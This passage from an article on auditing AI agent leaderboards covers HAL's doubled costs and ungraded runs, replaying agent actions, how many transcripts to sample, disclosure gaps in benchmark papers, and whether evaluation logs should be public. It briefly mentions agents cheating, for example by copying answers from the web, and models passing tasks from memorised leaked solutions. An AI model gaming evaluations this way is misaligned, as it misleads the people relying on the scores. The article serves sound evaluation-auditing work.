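If the result does not match, an auditor can find out what the evaluator's software did by trying other rules until one matches. In all 133 HAL passes with token counts, the reported usage equalled the sum over all spans, so summing over all spans was the rule behind the doubled costs. Of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could match to a log, 44 had a doubled cost.

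HAL's costs would therefore have passed step 2 if the auditor had used HAL's rule. The comparison in step 4 shows that the rule is wrong.

Counting graded runs is easy if the grader writes its own log entry. HAL's logs had no such entry, so Liu had to infer from the stored actions whether the grader had run. Liu first checked for the grader's actions only at the end of each run's action list, which missed 73 graded Generalist runs. Liu had already reported figures based on this rule to HAL's maintainers, and posted a correction two months later.

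The mistake made HAL's problem look worse than it was. An auditor can check this kind of rule by reading a few runs from each group before counting.

### Replaying the agent's actions

The agent's own actions are the ones that match a tool call in the model's logged output. The auditor replays them by resetting the benchmark's database, executing the actions in order and running the original grader on the result. For Mia Li's flight change, the replay would look up reservation JK9O19, cancel it, make the new booking if the agent had made one, and compare the final database with the correct one. Liu replaced the language model and the simulated user with *stubs*, components that do nothing, so the replay cost almost nothing.

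The auditor should first replay runs with known grades. If the replay doesn't reproduce some grades, the auditor should check whether the mismatches mostly raise or mostly lower the score. Nearly all the mismatches in Liu's replay of the Generalist's graded runs lowered its score, so they could not have produced the finding.

Liu also recomputed the HAL figures with a second program, written independently of the first. This is a good way to catch coding mistakes, but if both programs follow the same wrong rule, they will produce the same wrong figures.

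Grading every run substantially changed the rankings. HAL's archive has 27 complete passes by the Generalist and Tool-Calling scaffolds on the 41 tasks that Liu compared. These passes form 351 pairs, and the order reversed in 48 of them, or about 14%.

Replay works for TAU-bench because its database behaves the same way every time and fits in a file. An auditor cannot replay a run on a live website that has since changed, or in a container that the evaluator deleted without saving its files. If a run stopped too early, a replay also cannot show what the agent would have done next.

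### How many transcripts to read

An auditor has to read transcripts to find problems that recomputing the result will not reveal, such as an agent copying an answer from the web or a reference solution contradicting the airline's policy. How many transcripts to read depends on what the auditor wants to rule out.

If a share p of the transcripts have a fault, the chance that n random transcripts include none of them is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time is

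p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

An auditor who reads 100 random transcripts and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of all runs are faulty. In a set of 10,000 runs, that still allows nearly 300 faulty ones. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes 299 clean transcripts.

| Random transcripts read, all clean | Highest fault rate still plausible |
|---|---|
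| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single fault among 100 transcripts raises the limit to about 4.7%. Ruling out 1% would then take 473 transcripts with no second fault.

These figures assume that the reader notices every fault. If the reader notices only 80% of faults, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% after 100 apparently clean transcripts, and ruling out a rate of 1% would require 373 such transcripts.

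The sample may also provide less information about each agent than about the whole archive. If 100 transcripts come equally from ten agents, each agent has only ten, and one with ten clean transcripts could still have a fault rate of 26%. Repeated attempts at the same task cause a similar problem. A wrong reference solution affects every attempt at its task, so 100 transcripts that cover 20 tasks are a sample of only 20 for estimating how many tasks are faulty. If 20 tasks sampled from a large benchmark are all clean, 14% of its tasks could still be faulty. On a benchmark with only 50 tasks, reading at least one run of each is better.

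A random sample is an inefficient way to find rare faults. The 58 HAL airline records in which only the grader made tool calls are 2.5% of the 2,334. A random sample of 100 would miss all 58 about 8% of the time, and would usually include only two or three. A program that lists every record with stored actions but no tool calls from the model would find them all. Other runs worth targeting include:

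- runs whose grade did not recur on replay
- fails in which the agent made the required change
- passes with very few tool calls
- tasks that strong agents fail and weaker agents pass
- the shortest, longest and most expensive runs

The two samples need separate counts. If 12 of 40 transcripts chosen because they looked suspicious turn out to be faulty, the auditor can't use that 30% to estimate the fault rate in the whole archive.

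### Reporting the findings

A useful report to the maintainers includes the affected rows, one short example and a script that reproduces the result. Liu posted the three HAL findings on the dataset's public discussion page on 3 September 2026 and released the scripts the same day. Liu also reported the TAU-bench and τ²-bench problems to those projects.

On 7 October, just under five weeks later, a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three errors on its own copy of the archive. The team had already put notices on the leaderboard, dated 5 October. As of 3 November, the maintainers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied.

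HAL's stored logs and leaderboard rows also had not changed by 3 November. The project had archived its code repository in July, before Liu's report. Someone who downloaded the logs in August, or copied a cost figure into a paper, would never see the notices.

Liu therefore proposes that maintainers add a machine-readable *errata file* to the dataset. It would list each known error, the records it affects and the rule for correcting them. The rule has to be precise. HAL's notice tells users to remove the reference solution's actions from the records, but a program that deletes every action matching the reference solution would also delete the agent's own correct actions. If the agent in Mia Li's case cancelled JK9O19, its corrected record would look as if it had done nothing.

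An errata file covers one dataset. Kirgis and colleagues suggest a public registry of known faults for each benchmark, because reports of them are now scattered across papers, blog posts and social media.

### How much one audit can establish

Liu's audit has a single author and covers two leaderboards. Its HAL findings are still well supported, because the HAL maintainers, who had the most reason to dispute them, reproduced all three. The τ²-bench maintainers have not confirmed the findings about their leaderboard, although Liu's re-grade of one banking submission matched the official score exactly.

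Liu also predicts that many other leaderboards have similar undiscovered errors, arguing that the conditions behind each error, such as a grader that waits for a particular ending, are common to many benchmarks and harnesses.

The argument is a good reason to check other leaderboards, but it doesn't show how many have errors. HAL and τ²-bench are unusual in publishing enough for an audit, and outsiders can't tell whether leaderboards with private logs are run more or less carefully. Liu does not think the errors overturn broad comparisons, such as which generation of models is stronger, but they matter for the finer comparisons of scaffolds and costs that these leaderboards encourage.

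### How much published work can be audited

An audit can't begin unless the evaluator has disclosed what was run. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the published material did not show whether the scores were comparable.

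They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of disclosure. Eight introduced agent benchmarks, and four introduced static ones, such as sets of exam questions or short programming problems. For each kind, a paper scored 1 if it and its public code gave the information, 0.5 if they gave part of it and 0 if they gave none.

| What the paper discloses | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
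|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models or identified its test environment by a *digest*, a fingerprint of the exact container. Several gave a tag instead, but a tag is a label that its owner can later attach to different contents.

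Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold row, which applies only to agents, pulls down the agent papers' mean. Their own figures contradict this, since the mean without that row is 0.36. The cost scores are also inconsistent. MBPP, a static benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing power used in training, but SWE-bench reported this too and got 0 because it did not give the cost of running the models. Without the cost scores, the means are 0.47 and 0.71, so the gap shrinks only a little.

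The study is a pilot, and one person did all the scoring in a single pass. For two of the agent papers, that person had only the abstract and the code repository. The scores describe papers that introduced benchmarks, so they don't show how well later users of those benchmarks report their results. A paper could also score 1.0 without releasing any transcripts.

The release for *Identical Runs, Different Results* has one row for every run, a program that checks that all the paper's counts add up, and a file that links each headline claim to the command that reproduces it. An outsider can recompute the statistics and read the code that agents delivered in two of the three studies, but can't follow how the agents arrived at that code, because the release leaves out 43 GB of full logs. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of AI judges that compare versions of an agent, used public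 benchmark data, but its code is in a private repository and the individual judgements are on the author's computer, so nobody else can recompute its results from the original records.

In July 2026, OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-bench Pro, found about 30% of the tasks broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months before. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks. Without them, nobody else can calculate a score on the sound tasks or check whether other reviewers would agree with the labels. For TAU-bench Airline, two groups published their lists, which could then be compared and differed on nine tasks.

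Results on private benchmarks are even harder to audit. Ganhotra cites the launch of GPT-5.5, when OpenAI reported 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark without describing its tasks or how anyone had checked them.

### Should logs be public?

Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs by default with new models, benchmarks and major leaderboards. Kapoor and colleagues released all of HAL's logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, and the maintainers of SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release theirs. Kirgis and colleagues expect others to object because of contamination, privacy and trade secrets.

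Contamination is the most serious objection to publishing a benchmark's logs. A transcript contains the task, and a successful one also contains a solution, so a model trained on it could later pass the task from memory. HAL encrypts its transcripts to keep out automated scrapers, but the passphrase is public, so a developer who wants the answers can still decrypt them.

The privacy risk of publishing logs depends on the data in them. TAU-bench's customers are invented, so its transcripts expose nobody, but a company's logs of real conversations would expose its customers. Removing personal details can also remove information an auditor needs. If a company replaces every reservation number with the same placeholder, an auditor can't tell that the agent cancelled the wrong booking. Giving each reservation its own code name would hide the number and keep the error visible.

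Trade secrets are harder to remove, because a transcript may include the company's prompts and the model's reasoning. Some logs are also dangerous to release, such as the record of a successful attack in a cybersecurity test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the evaluation.

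Kirgis and colleagues propose a compromise called *gated access*, in which approved independent evaluators can read anonymised transcripts that the public cannot. This deals with most of the objections, but it gives whoever controls access some power over who finds the errors. Liu could examine HAL without anyone's permission, whereas a company might turn down an unknown researcher or ask to approve the findings before publication. Gated access is a credible substitute for open logs only if the eligibility rules are set in advance and auditors are free to publish.

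Much of an audit doesn't require transcripts. Auditors could do steps 2 to 4 with only a table of each run's grade, its reason for stopping, whether the grader ran, and the token counts and parent of each span. This table would have revealed both the doubled costs and the ungraded runs at HAL. Because it contains no answers, customer details or prompts, evaluators with good reasons to restrict their transcripts could still publish it.

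### Current recommendations

Official advice in the United States so far covers how evaluators should read their own logs. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, by CAISI, the NIST centre that studied cheating, encourages evaluators to share tools and methods for reviewing transcripts. It also describes a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute on building and validating scanners. It does not require evaluators to publish logs.

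Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, including members of the HAL team, address the software more directly in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, a survey dated 19 October 2026 (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues). According to Liu, the survey describes harnesses and automatic graders as "new surfaces for scrutiny" and recommends version control for every component of a benchmark. It also warns that the default metrics of a widely used framework have a great deal of influence. Its example of good shared infrastructure is HAL's standard cost reporting, where Liu found doubled costs in some rows. Version control would help explain a score that changes after a re-grade, but would not reveal a call counted twice or a grader that never ran.

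*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a disclosure card for each benchmark submission. The card includes what the harness logged, in what format, and whether anyone can audit the failures afterwards. Ghosh (2026) argues more generally in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to check or build on.

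An evaluator who wants a result to be auditable should release:

- one row per run, with the task, the grade, whether the grader ran and why the run stopped
- the exact versions of the model, scaffold, harness, grader and task data, and the date of the runs
- token counts for every model call, with response identifiers, parent spans and the prices used
- the transcripts, or the terms on which independent auditors can read them, with the author of every entry marked
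- the script that turns the rows into each published number
- task-by-task results of any internal audit
- an errata file stored with the data, and an address for reporting errors
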